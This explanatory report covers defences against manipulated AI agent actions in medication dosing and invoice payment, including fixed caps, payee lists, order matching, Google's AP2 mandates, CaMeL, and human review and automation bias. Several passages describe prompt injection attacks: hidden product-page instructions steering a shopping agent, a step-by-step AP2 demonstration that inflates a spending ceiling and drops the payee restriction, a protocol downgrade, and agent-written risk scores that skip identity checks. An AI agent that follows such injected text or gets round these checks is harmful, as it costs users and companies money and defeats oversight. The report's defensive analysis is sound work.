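Several recent studies combine language models with dosing rules, but they don't use the rules to check the model's output before it becomes an order. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* tested a system for hospital patients with pneumonia. Physicians wrote rules about severity, forbidden combinations, and liver and kidney function, and the system inserted them into the model's prompt. This may well improve ordinary recommendations, but it is a weak safeguard against an attacker because the rules are only text in the prompt, which injected text can contradict.

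Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, instead connected a small clinical model to a large database of facts about drugs and the body, and trained it to prefer answers that respect physiological limits. A separate rule engine scored the model's answers on a benchmark of 2,500 scenarios. The trained model scored 86.4%, 21.2 percentage points higher than a standard training method achieved.

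This is an improvement, but the rule engine only measured the answers and did not block any. If it can recognize an unsafe answer during a test, a hospital could presumably use it to stop the same answer before it becomes an order. The two approaches can be used together, since a better-trained model would also trigger fewer blocks.

*MedGuardBench* comes closer to a separate check by training a second model to judge whether an answer is safe for a particular patient and to name the detail in the patient's profile that creates the risk. Making the model write out a check of each part of the profile reduced false alarms for most models tested. A checker like this could catch a normal dose that is wrong for one patient, which a simple table cannot. But the checker is also a language model, so an attacker might be able to manipulate it.

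The results of *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* are another reason not to replace rules with a model. The study tested language models as an alternative to rule-based alerts on 91 prescribing errors from 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with the best model did better than either alone, but was only 61% accurate. These errors were more varied than simple overdoses, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would miss a tenfold dose. But a hospital has little reason to accept any missed tenfold doses, because comparing each dose with a table of limits can catch them all if the inputs are correct.

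None of these four studies measures how many manipulated doses a blocking check would stop, so the best evidence for fixed limits on AI orders comes from infusion pumps and from Ghafouri's checker, which examined faulty agent runs after the fact. Comparing a dose with a limit probably works equally well whether a person or an AI proposed the dose. But manipulated doses may differ in size from human errors, and an attacker who knows the limits could aim just below them.

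### A route for exceptions

Some patients need doses outside a table's limits. Kuitunen and colleagues chose only soft limits, which staff can override, because doctors in neonatal intensive care sometimes have to exceed the usual maximum. A hard limit on an agent's orders is easier to justify, since a doctor can still prescribe the dose without the agent. But the patient must not have to wait while staff work out how to do that.

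*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that let an order continue after the user takes a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. When an AI agent's order is blocked, the software could send it directly to a named pharmacist with the limit and the patient's weight and kidney function from the record. The request should omit the agent's explanation or show it separately, because it may repeat the text that caused the error.

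The request also needs a deadline. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within, say, 15 minutes for an urgent drug, the software should alert another person and tell the treating doctor that the order is still on hold. Some patients in Strom and colleagues' trial waited for warfarin or an antibiotic and needed someone to notice the delay.

A hospital should also track how often pharmacists approve requests to exceed each limit. If they approve nine out of ten requests for the same limit, it is probably too low for the hospital's patients, and the pharmacists will get used to approving them. Raising that limit, or adding a separate entry for patients who need more, reduces the number of requests and makes it more likely that a pharmacist will examine each one.

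## The case for fixed payment limits outside the model

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices but caps each payment at 500 euros and each day's total at 2,000. If injected text changes a 400-euro invoice to 4,000 euros, a few lines of code outside the model block the payment. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points companies that deploy agents towards such controls.

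Fixed limits can be more exact for payments than for doses. A company's order records usually contain the correct amount for an invoice, so software can hold any payment that differs from it by even a cent. But a payment can go to almost any account in the world, and an attacker can repeat small payments until they add up to a large sum.

The table shows how four limits would handle changes to a 400-euro invoice. Besides the two caps, the company has a list of approved suppliers with their account numbers, and software that compares each invoice with the order and the delivery.

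| Altered payment | Cap of 500 per payment | Cap of 2,000 per day | Approved payees | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to the supplier | Blocks | Blocks | Passes | Blocks |
| 480 to the supplier | Passes | Passes | Passes | Blocks |
| 400 to the attacker's account | Passes | Passes | Blocks | Passes, because the amount is right |
| 400 to the supplier, twice | Passes | Passes | Passes | Blocks the second payment |
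| 490 to the attacker's account, five times | Passes | Blocks the fifth payment | Blocks all five | Blocks all five, because there is no order |

The payee list and matching payments to orders together stop every change in the table. The caps still matter because they limit how much the company can lose when those two limits fail. Lists and order records can be wrong, and some payments have no order to match.

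### Caps on single payments and on totals

An attacker who knows about the 500-euro cap could have the agent send 490 euros at a time. The code allows the first four payments, which total 1,960 euros. It blocks the fifth, which would bring the total to 2,450 euros, but would still allow a payment of 40 euros.

Without the daily cap, every payment of 490 euros would go through. A hundred of them would cost the company 49,000 euros, and the payments would stop only when the account ran out of money or an employee noticed and intervened.

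With only a daily cap, the company could lose up to 14,000 euros if nobody checks the account for a week, so it makes sense to add a monthly cap. Counting by calendar day also means the agent could pay 1,960 euros at 23:55 and the same again at 00:05. The code can avoid this by adding up payments from the previous 24 hours instead.

The running total has to include payments still in progress. Suppose the total stands at 1,470 euros and two agents each request a payment of 490 euros at the same moment. If the code compares both requests with the old total, it passes both, and the company spends 2,450 euros. The code should reserve each amount before it checks the next request.

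Caps can also delay legitimate payments. If an attacker uses up the day's allowance, every real invoice has to wait until the next day. Separate allowances for each supplier would help, but each new supplier would then raise the total an agent could spend without anyone having approved a higher amount. Dakota, a payments platform, therefore lets a customer add a payee to an agent's permissions only if those permissions include an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments in a period. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

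### Approved payees

A payee list would stop many of the diverted payments in published tests, including the one in *AutoDojo*, where an ordinary-looking bill listed a new account for the payee. The code has to compare account numbers as well as names, since a fraudulent bill can carry the real supplier's name. It also has to take the account number from the list, not the bill.

As with a dose table, the agent must not be able to edit the list. A person should confirm any new account by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

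A payee list delays payment of the first invoice from a new supplier. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier who is already on the list, or an agent that pays the right supplier too much.

### Matching the invoice to the order and the delivery

The change from 400 to 480 euros passes both caps and the payee list. To catch it, the company needs three-way matching. Suppose it ordered 20 boxes of gloves at 20 euros each, and the warehouse recorded receiving all 20. The software calculates 400 euros from those two records, compares that with the 480 on the payment request, and holds the payment. If only 15 boxes had arrived, it would hold any payment above 300 euros.

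Once the company has paid for the 20 boxes, the software marks the order as settled. A second request for the same boxes then fails, even if it has a new invoice number.

Companies often accept small differences between the expected amount and the payment to allow for shipping costs or rounding, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If the software accepts a 5% difference, it would let through a payment of 420 euros instead of 400. On an invoice for 100,000 euros, it would let through an extra 5,000, so the tolerance should also have a fixed maximum in euros.

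Matching an invoice to the order and delivery records is reliable only if those records are correct. If an agent placed the order after reading a manipulated price, the order and the invoice will show the same wrong amount. The agent that pays therefore shouldn't be able to change orders or delivery records, and the company should have a person confirm the price, or check it against a price list, when it orders.

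Many bills, such as those for rent, electricity and legal fees, have no order or delivery. Software can compare rent with the contract and an electricity bill with earlier ones, but a person probably has to review a lawyer's first bill.

Nobody appears to have measured how many altered amounts a company that uses AI agents would catch by matching payments to orders. The comparison is simple arithmetic, so the number caught depends mostly on how many payments have a reliable order to compare against.

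### A hard block that was missing at Citigroup

A trading error at Citigroup shows what can happen when the person who made a mistake can dismiss the warning about it.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at the bank's London trading business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, described what happened next in their 2024 notices.

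The trading system displayed a pop-up with 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss the pop-up without reading the rest. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the day. It sold $1.4 billion worth before the trader cancelled the order.

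The Financial Conduct Authority criticized the bank for having no hard block to reject the whole basket. The order was more than 7,600 times as large as the trader intended, so even a generous limit on the total would have stopped it. The two regulators fined the bank a combined sum of about £62 million.

No AI was involved in this error, but an agent can just as easily put a number in the wrong field of a tool call. The case also shows that partial blocks are worth having but can still leave a huge loss. The blocks removed more than half of the order, but the algorithm still sold about 24 times what the trader intended.

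### Approval tied to one amount and one payee

A payment can also change after a person has approved it. The EU's second Payment Services Directive addresses this with a rule called dynamic linking. When a customer pays online, the bank generally has to check two independent proofs of identity, such as a fingerprint and possession of a phone. Dynamic linking requires the bank to tie that check to a specific amount and payee.

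Under the EU's technical standards, the bank shows the customer the amount and the payee, then generates an authentication code valid only for that combination. If either changes, the code becomes invalid and the customer has to approve the payment again. Software that intercepts an approved payment of 400 euros therefore can't raise the amount to 900 or send it to a different payee.

A bank may skip the identity check for small payments and for payees the customer has listed as trusted. An online payment of up to 30 euros qualifies as long as the customer's payments since the last check don't total more than 100 euros or number more than five. This works much like a cap on each payment combined with a cumulative cap.

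Dynamic linking protects whatever payment the customer approved, even if that payment was wrong. If an agent changes 400 to 480 before the customer sees the payment, the code will be valid for 480. The rule also depends on somebody being there to approve the exact amount, which isn't the case when an agent buys something while its user is asleep.

### How Google's payment protocol sets limits

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers payments made with the user present and, since version 0.2 came out in April 2026, purchases made in the user's absence. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described that version as of October 2026. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for logging in and proving identity.

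AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. A shopping agent finds products and fills the cart. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor handles the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase. The trusted surface is a screen where the user reads and approves the terms, and it must run on ordinary code, without a language model.

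Permission takes the form of a mandate, a digital record with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorizing one finished cart at one price.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact cart and amount | Conditions, such as a maximum amount and a list of merchants |
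| Who signs the open mandates | Nobody, since none are needed | The user, or a trusted agent provider on the user's behalf |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The user, or a trusted agent provider on the user's behalf | The shopping agent, with its own key |
| Who verifies the checkout mandate | The merchant | The merchant, who also checks the conditions |
| Who verifies the payment mandate | The credential provider and the payment processor | The same parties, who also check the conditions |

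In one example from the documentation, a user shopping for limited-edition sneakers signs an open payment mandate that allows up to $200, names one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199, the merchant signs the cart, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

Both closed mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the signed cart. If anyone changes the price to $210, the hash no longer matches the cart. The agent could sign a new payment mandate for $210, but that would exceed the $200 limit, so the credential provider has to refuse it.

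When the user is present, this is close to dynamic linking because the user approves one amount and one payee. The agent has more room to make mistakes when the user is absent, because the approval then covers a range of amounts.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes most of the limits described above:

- An amount range sets a maximum, and optionally a minimum, in one currency. A payment in another currency fails.
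- A payee list names the merchants that may receive the money.
- A recurrence rule sets how often the agent may pay and, optionally, how many times.
- A budget limits the total. The verifier adds the new amount to all earlier payments under the mandate and rejects it if the sum is too high.

The budget cannot be set per day, so a company that wanted a daily cap of 2,000 euros would need to issue a new mandate every day and let the old one expire.

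Developers also need to be careful with units. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. AP2 gives no unit for the budget, and the example there is 1000.00. If a developer entered a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the verifier's software read the figure as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible. It therefore treats every model and agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to verify the mandates. Injected text may still lead an agent to make a bad purchase, so the design relies on the limits to cap the loss.

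The protection against repeated purchases is less consistent with that assumption. AP2 requires the shopping agent not to use the same open mandate for a second cart until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Verifiers may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. A manipulated agent might ignore the requirement, so a company should have the verifier refuse a second purchase unless the mandate includes a recurrence rule and a budget.

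### Manipulation before anyone signs

A signature protects a transaction only after someone signs it. By then, the agent has chosen the product, filled the cart and drafted any limits, and text from a merchant could have influenced all three.

*Whispers of Wealth* tested the first of these steps in version 0.1 of the protocol, using a shopping agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked to find outdoor basketball shoes. Without an attack, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten trials. With an instruction hidden in a product description, it ranked the attacker's product first in all ten. Six of those rankings clearly contradicted the user's wishes, for example by ignoring a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the instruction's effect is harder to judge.

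Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, which is still high. But the study measured rankings and did not alter any amounts. The user was also present in this version and would have seen the product and price before signing, so the result doesn't show how often someone would have bought the wrong shoes.

In a related test from the same study, a user who claimed a different identity got the agent to reveal data from another customer's account in two of ten trials. Mandates do not prevent such leaks, because no purchase is involved.

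*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examined version 0.2 more broadly. It lists 48 threats and rates eight of them high in at least one of five system configurations. Each rating is the average of a standard severity score for software flaws and a score for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, reduced by 3% because nobody has observed the attacks in production. For example, the threat that injected text influences a mandate before signing scores 8.3 and 6.5, which gives a rating of 7.2, above the 7.0 minimum for a high rating.

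Eight independent raters scored a sample of the threats and chose the same band in 111 of 120 ratings. The bands therefore seem reproducible, but they reflect expert judgment of severity and don't measure how often an attack works.

Aviv and colleagues also demonstrated attacks that cover all eight high-rated threats. They had to build their own test system because no complete public one existed. One of the five demonstrations they describe in detail raises a spending limit:

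1. A user asks the agent to buy one camera for at most $50 while the user is away.
2. The agent includes a second model that compares the proposed limits with the user's request. A careless update to this model's instructions has told it to accept differences that seem justified.
3. The merchant's product page claims that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
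4. The merchant's price tool returns a range from $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent turns this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no payee restriction.
5. The second model raises no objection. The trusted surface shows the user the $80 ceiling as spare room for checkout, and the user signs.
6. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment passes every check.

The limit still works here, because the merchant can't charge $81. But AP2's limit on losses offers less protection when an attacker can help set it. The missing payee restriction is arguably worse than the extra $30, because it would let a manipulated agent spend the money with any merchant.

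The attack works only if several things go wrong, including the faulty update and a user accepting the on-screen explanation. Aviv and colleagues don't report how often real users would accept it.

Each technical failure has a proposed fix. Code outside the model should apply the rule about differences, and the agent should reject instructions that don't belong to an approved release. Merchant text may report a price, but it must not be used to justify raising the ceiling or omitting a restriction. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum and block signing if that maximum exceeds the user's limit or if the user hasn't explicitly agreed to leave the payee open.

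The last fix works only if the user enters the $50 limit directly into the trusted surface, for example through a form. If the agent passes the number along, the text that raised the ceiling could also raise the limit the agent reports.

The other four demonstrations don't change an amount, but two of them weaken checks that protect payments. In one, an attacker uses a web address one character different from the real one to move the agent to version 0.1, which lacks the newer defenses against reusing a mandate. The fix is to cancel the purchase unless the address matches exactly. In the other, a thief with a stolen card number runs the shopping agent and writes a low risk score into the payment data, so the credential provider and payment processor skip the extra identity check. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface should collect these risk signals, but Google's sample code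 let the agent write them. Aviv and colleagues would accept the signals only if an authorized source had signed them.

The remaining two demonstrations exploit shared infrastructure. In one, a merchant gets the credential provider to perform restricted operations, and in the other, a merchant obtains payment credentials that belong to a rival's customer. The fixes are to verify each requester's identity and role, and to store each merchant's records separately.

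### Keeping untrusted text out of the tool call

A limit can also depend on where a number came from. Wang and colleagues found that defenses that examine tool calls can miss an altered value. A rule that allows account numbers only from the supplier list would reject a number copied from an email, even if the call looked ordinary.

To apply such a rule, software has to track each value from its source to the tool call. This is hard when one model reads everything. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids the problem by dividing the work between two models and a program. For a glove invoice, it could work like this:

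1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the latest invoice from the supplier, extracts the total and pays it to the account on the supplier list.
2. The second model reads the invoice and extracts the total. It has no access to tools, so an instruction in the invoice can't make it send money.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source.
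4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the company's rules and blocks the call if a value comes from a forbidden source.

Hidden text in the invoice can't add a second payment or change the account, because the first model never reads the invoice. But the amount comes from the invoice by design, so hidden text could make the second model return 480 instead of 400, and the program would pay 480. To prevent this, CaMeL still needs a rule that the amount must match the purchase order.

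The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with injected text. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense, and its models had to process nearly three times as much text. The guarantees cover where data may go and which tools the agent may call under the rules someone has written, but not whether the data is true.

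Later systems apply the same idea. Microsoft researchers' FIDES, also from 2025, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate software through the screen. A planner writes all the steps and alternatives before it sees any screen content. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also manipulate the screen so that the agent chose the wrong planned alternative.

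How much a company loses by fixing the plan in advance therefore seems to depend on how predictable the work is. Routine invoices from known suppliers follow the same few steps, so the loss would probably be small. A disputed invoice is harder because the next step depends on the contents of the supplier's email, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

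## The case for human sign-off, and how well people catch errors

An employee can phone a supplier about an odd invoice, which software that matches payments to orders can't do. If someone has recorded a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, a table of dose limits won't reveal the mistake, but a nurse at the bedside can see that the child is much lighter than the record says and weigh the child to check.

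People also learn things that nobody has written down. A patient may mention that she has already taken today's tablets. A manager may know that the cleaning company's contract ended last month. An attacker who plants text in a document cannot influence this knowledge.

Sign-off also makes somebody responsible. A medical board can discipline a doctor who carelessly approves a dangerous dose, and a company can dismiss a manager who approves a suspicious payment without checking it. Neither can do that to a language model. The person who signs has a reason to check, and a harmed patient knows whom to ask for an explanation.

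But these advantages depend on the reviewer's position. Someone who approves 200 orders a day from a screen, without meeting a patient or calling a supplier, may have little information that the software lacks.

### Who recommends or requires human oversight

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before an AI system carries them out. Excessive agency means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. Developers can build the approval step into the agent's tool or the system that receives the tool call, such as the payment software. SC Media reports that excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications, up from sixth in 2025.

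Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a hospital could comply without a signature on each order.

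These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring. The later one applies to AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws, which probably includes much dosing software, since it often counts as a medical device. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list, so an ordinary payment agent probably falls outside Article 14.

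### Errors that doctors left in AI drafts

Researchers can measure automation bias with seeded errors, which are mistakes they plant in the work to see who catches them. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* study, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor fixed all four.

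Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed that error.

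At least 13 doctors missed each error, but only seven to nine sent the faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how much its doctors are checking.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The study had no comparison group answering the same messages without AI, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made on their own. Also, none of the four errors was a wrong dose.

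Review works much better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers probably expected them, and a misheard word often looks out of place. An altered dose within the usual range doesn't look out of place or give reviewers a reason to expect an error.

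### Faulty advice for doctors trained in AI

Training doctors to question AI does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

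Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with the faulty set. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Nobody had to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did.

The average probably understates the effect of a single faulty recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three.

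The comparison group received good AI advice, though, so part of the gap could reflect the loss of useful help rather than the influence of bad advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also measured diagnoses, so it is only indirect evidence of whether an approver would catch a wrong dose.

### What nurses' double checks achieve

Hospitals have long used a form of sign-off in which a second nurse checks a drug before the first nurse gives it. Studies of these checks cover doses but don't involve AI.

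Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 (1%) received an independent check, in which the first nurse shares nothing that could influence the second nurse's result. The first nurse shared such information for 92.5% of the 3,563 doses.

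Where policy required a double check, doses had similar error rates with and without one. The result is imprecise because nurses skipped or cut short the check for only 231 doses. It is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses and did so for 416. Health System Sustainability gives error rates of 29 per 100 for the doses they checked and 37 per 100 for the rest, with fewer dose errors in the checked group. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to do. They may also choose to check when the ward is quiet and mistakes are less likely anyway, which an observational study can't rule out.

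*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks in a simulated emergency. Double checks caught a wrong vial every time, while single checks caught it 54% of the time, according to *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). For an error in a weight-based dose, double checks caught only 33% and single checks 9%. An approver has the harder of these two tasks when a manipulated dose is within range, because the drug is correct and only checking the calculation reveals the problem.

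In a randomized simulation published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors. Independent double checks caught 77.7% of the errors, and single checks caught 66.3%. Almost all of the benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% with a partner. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a partner, a difference that could be due to chance.

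ISMP cites detection rates of up to 95% for other double checks, including one from an experiment in which pharmacists looked for planted errors. But *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors on hospital wards. None of the studies measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients. Detection rates range from 9% to 100%, so a hospital can't assume a standard rate for human review and needs to measure its own.

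### How rare errors wear down attention

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 proposals and injected text has altered five of them. A reviewer who catches 60% of altered proposals stops three and lets two through. The table shows the same calculation with catch rates from the studies.

| Share of errors caught | Where the rate comes from | Altered proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | A double-check experiment with planted errors that ISMP cites | 0.25 of 5 |
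| 60% | Assumption for this example | 2 of 5 |
| 33% | Doctors reviewing AI drafts | 3.3 of 5 |
| 13.6% | Testers approving a coding agent's commands | 4.3 of 5 |
| 5% | The same test, after 50 or more earlier requests | 4.75 of 5 |

Most of these rates probably overstate how well a reviewer would catch errors in the example, because errors were much more common in the experiments. Biro and colleagues planted errors in four of 18 drafts, and Qazi and colleagues in three of six recommendations. In the example, one proposal in 200 is altered. Someone who reviews 20 proposals a day would see an altered one about every ten working days, and would have no reason to regret approving proposals quickly on the other days.

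False alarms make this worse. If the reviewer also questions 2% of the 995 correct proposals, that adds about 20 unnecessary stops to the three justified ones. About seven in eight stops would then be unnecessary, and the reviewer might learn not to question proposals, much as hospital staff dismiss most soft-limit alerts.

The clearest evidence on volume comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for permission by default before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the proposals in the example above.

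In a more informative experiment from the same report, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

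Anthropic uses these results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A pharmacist with a real patient would presumably check more carefully. The decline during a session is more worrying, because the stakes stayed the same. But part of that decline may be because careless testers clicked faster and so reached 50 requests more often.

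Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. When people can switch off an approval step, they tend to do so where requests are most frequent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

A very large error can also get past two people. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. No AI was involved. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment several hours later.

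Citigroup mistakenly credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. The amount was almost 290 billion times too large, so any reasonable maximum would have blocked it. The error created a false record, but no money left the bank, and Citigroup said a transaction this large would not have gone through anyway (Entrepreneur, *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*). Lang (2025), in *Bank error in your favor*, adds that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year.

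The third employee caught the error by looking at account balances, which showed its effect. A company that uses a payment agent can similarly have one person approve payments and another compare the bank balance with expected spending. But the second check comes after the payment, and 90 minutes may be too late to recover an instant transfer.

### Designs that make review more effective

Changing the approval step can help reviewers more than telling them to be careful does. Researchers have tested some of these changes directly, but often in simulations or without AI.

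| Design | How researchers have tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off only above a risk threshold | Observational studies of double checks | Mixed |
| Source data beside the proposal | Experiment with language models as reviewers | Models caught more errors |
| Checklist with specific instructions | Simulation with nurses | Nurses caught more wrong-patient errors |
| Reviewer works out the number first | Simulations of independent double checks | Helped experienced nurses |
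| Second approver | Simulations and observation on wards | Helped in simulations, but no clear benefit on wards where policy required it |
| Accuracy ratings beside AI advice | Randomized trial with doctors | Doctors scored higher |
| More time to refuse | No trial found | Unknown |

#### A risk threshold

Reviewers can give each proposal more attention when they have fewer to review. ISMP recommends double checks only for selected drugs, tasks and patients, for example when a hospital gives intravenous insulin, opioids or chemotherapy. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

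Suppose software sends only the 50 riskiest of the 1,000 proposals to a person, and four of the five altered ones are among them. The reviewer has to catch three of those four, or 75%, to match someone who reviews all 1,000 and catches 60% of the five. That seems achievable with so few proposals to read. But the fifth altered proposal goes through without review, and an attacker who knows the risk threshold will keep altered proposals below it.

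The threshold for human sign-off should therefore depend on more than the size of the dose or payment. A new payee, a first prescription or a number taken from an outside document can also be a reason to require it. Ordinary software has to apply these rules, because injected text could cause a model to label a payment as routine.

*Medical error in neonatal units* provides only weak evidence against selective checks. Among the 89 Italian units it surveyed, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than units that double-checked everything. If selective checking caused the errors, those with no second check should have reported the most. Differences between the units, such as size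 or willingness to report mistakes, are a more likely explanation.

#### Source data and specific instructions

The approval screen should show the exact dose from the tool call beside the weight, kidney function and previous dose from the patient's record. The AI's explanation should come last, if it appears at all. Ghafouri's experiment supports this design, but its judges were language models, and a similar test with doctors is still missing.

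For invoices, the reviewer's screen could show an image of the page next to the text the model extracted. White text on a white background would be invisible in the image but readable in the extracted text, so the reviewer could spot an amount or instruction that appears in only one of the two.

Specific instructions can help too. ISMP cites a simulation in which nurses with a general checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors. When the checklist included an explicit instruction to verify the patient's identity, they caught 80%. Similarly, an instruction to compare the weight on the screen with the child in the bed should be more useful than one to check the dose.

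#### Working out the number first

An approver who sees the AI's dose first may look for reasons to accept it. ISMP warns of a similar problem when a nurse announces the dose in a syringe and then asks a colleague to check it, since the colleague already knows which answer to expect.

To avoid this, the software can hide the agent's number until the reviewer enters their own. A doctor who wants to give an 18-kilogram child 10 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram would enter 180. If the agent has proposed 270, the software shows the difference, even though both doses are within the limits. A payment approver could read the purchase order and enter the amount before seeing the agent's number.

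This seems to be the best single-reviewer design for catching in-range manipulation, because it does not rely on the wrong number looking strange. It also gives up much of the time the agent saves, so it makes sense mainly for high-risk orders. The nurse trials tested independent checks between colleagues, and no published trial appears to have tested this method with doses proposed by an AI.

#### A second approver

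If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, they let through an average of 0.8 of the five altered proposals, instead of the two that one reviewer would miss. Real pairs often do worse because each relies on the other. In the March 2026 trial, the less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when working alone than when acting as the first of two checkers.

Two people who check independently can also make the same mistake if both use the same manipulated source. ISMP explains that a second person will usually catch a random slip, such as a miscalculation, but may repeat a mistake caused by a confusing label. Likewise, if an altered referral letter gives the child's weight as 30 kilograms instead of 18, two careful reviewers who rely on it will calculate the same wrong dose. The second reviewer needs another source, such as a scale, the patient or, for a payment, the supplier's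 phone number on file.

#### Accuracy ratings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, tested a way to warn reviewers about weak advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light color. The ratings came from the average of three language models from different families.

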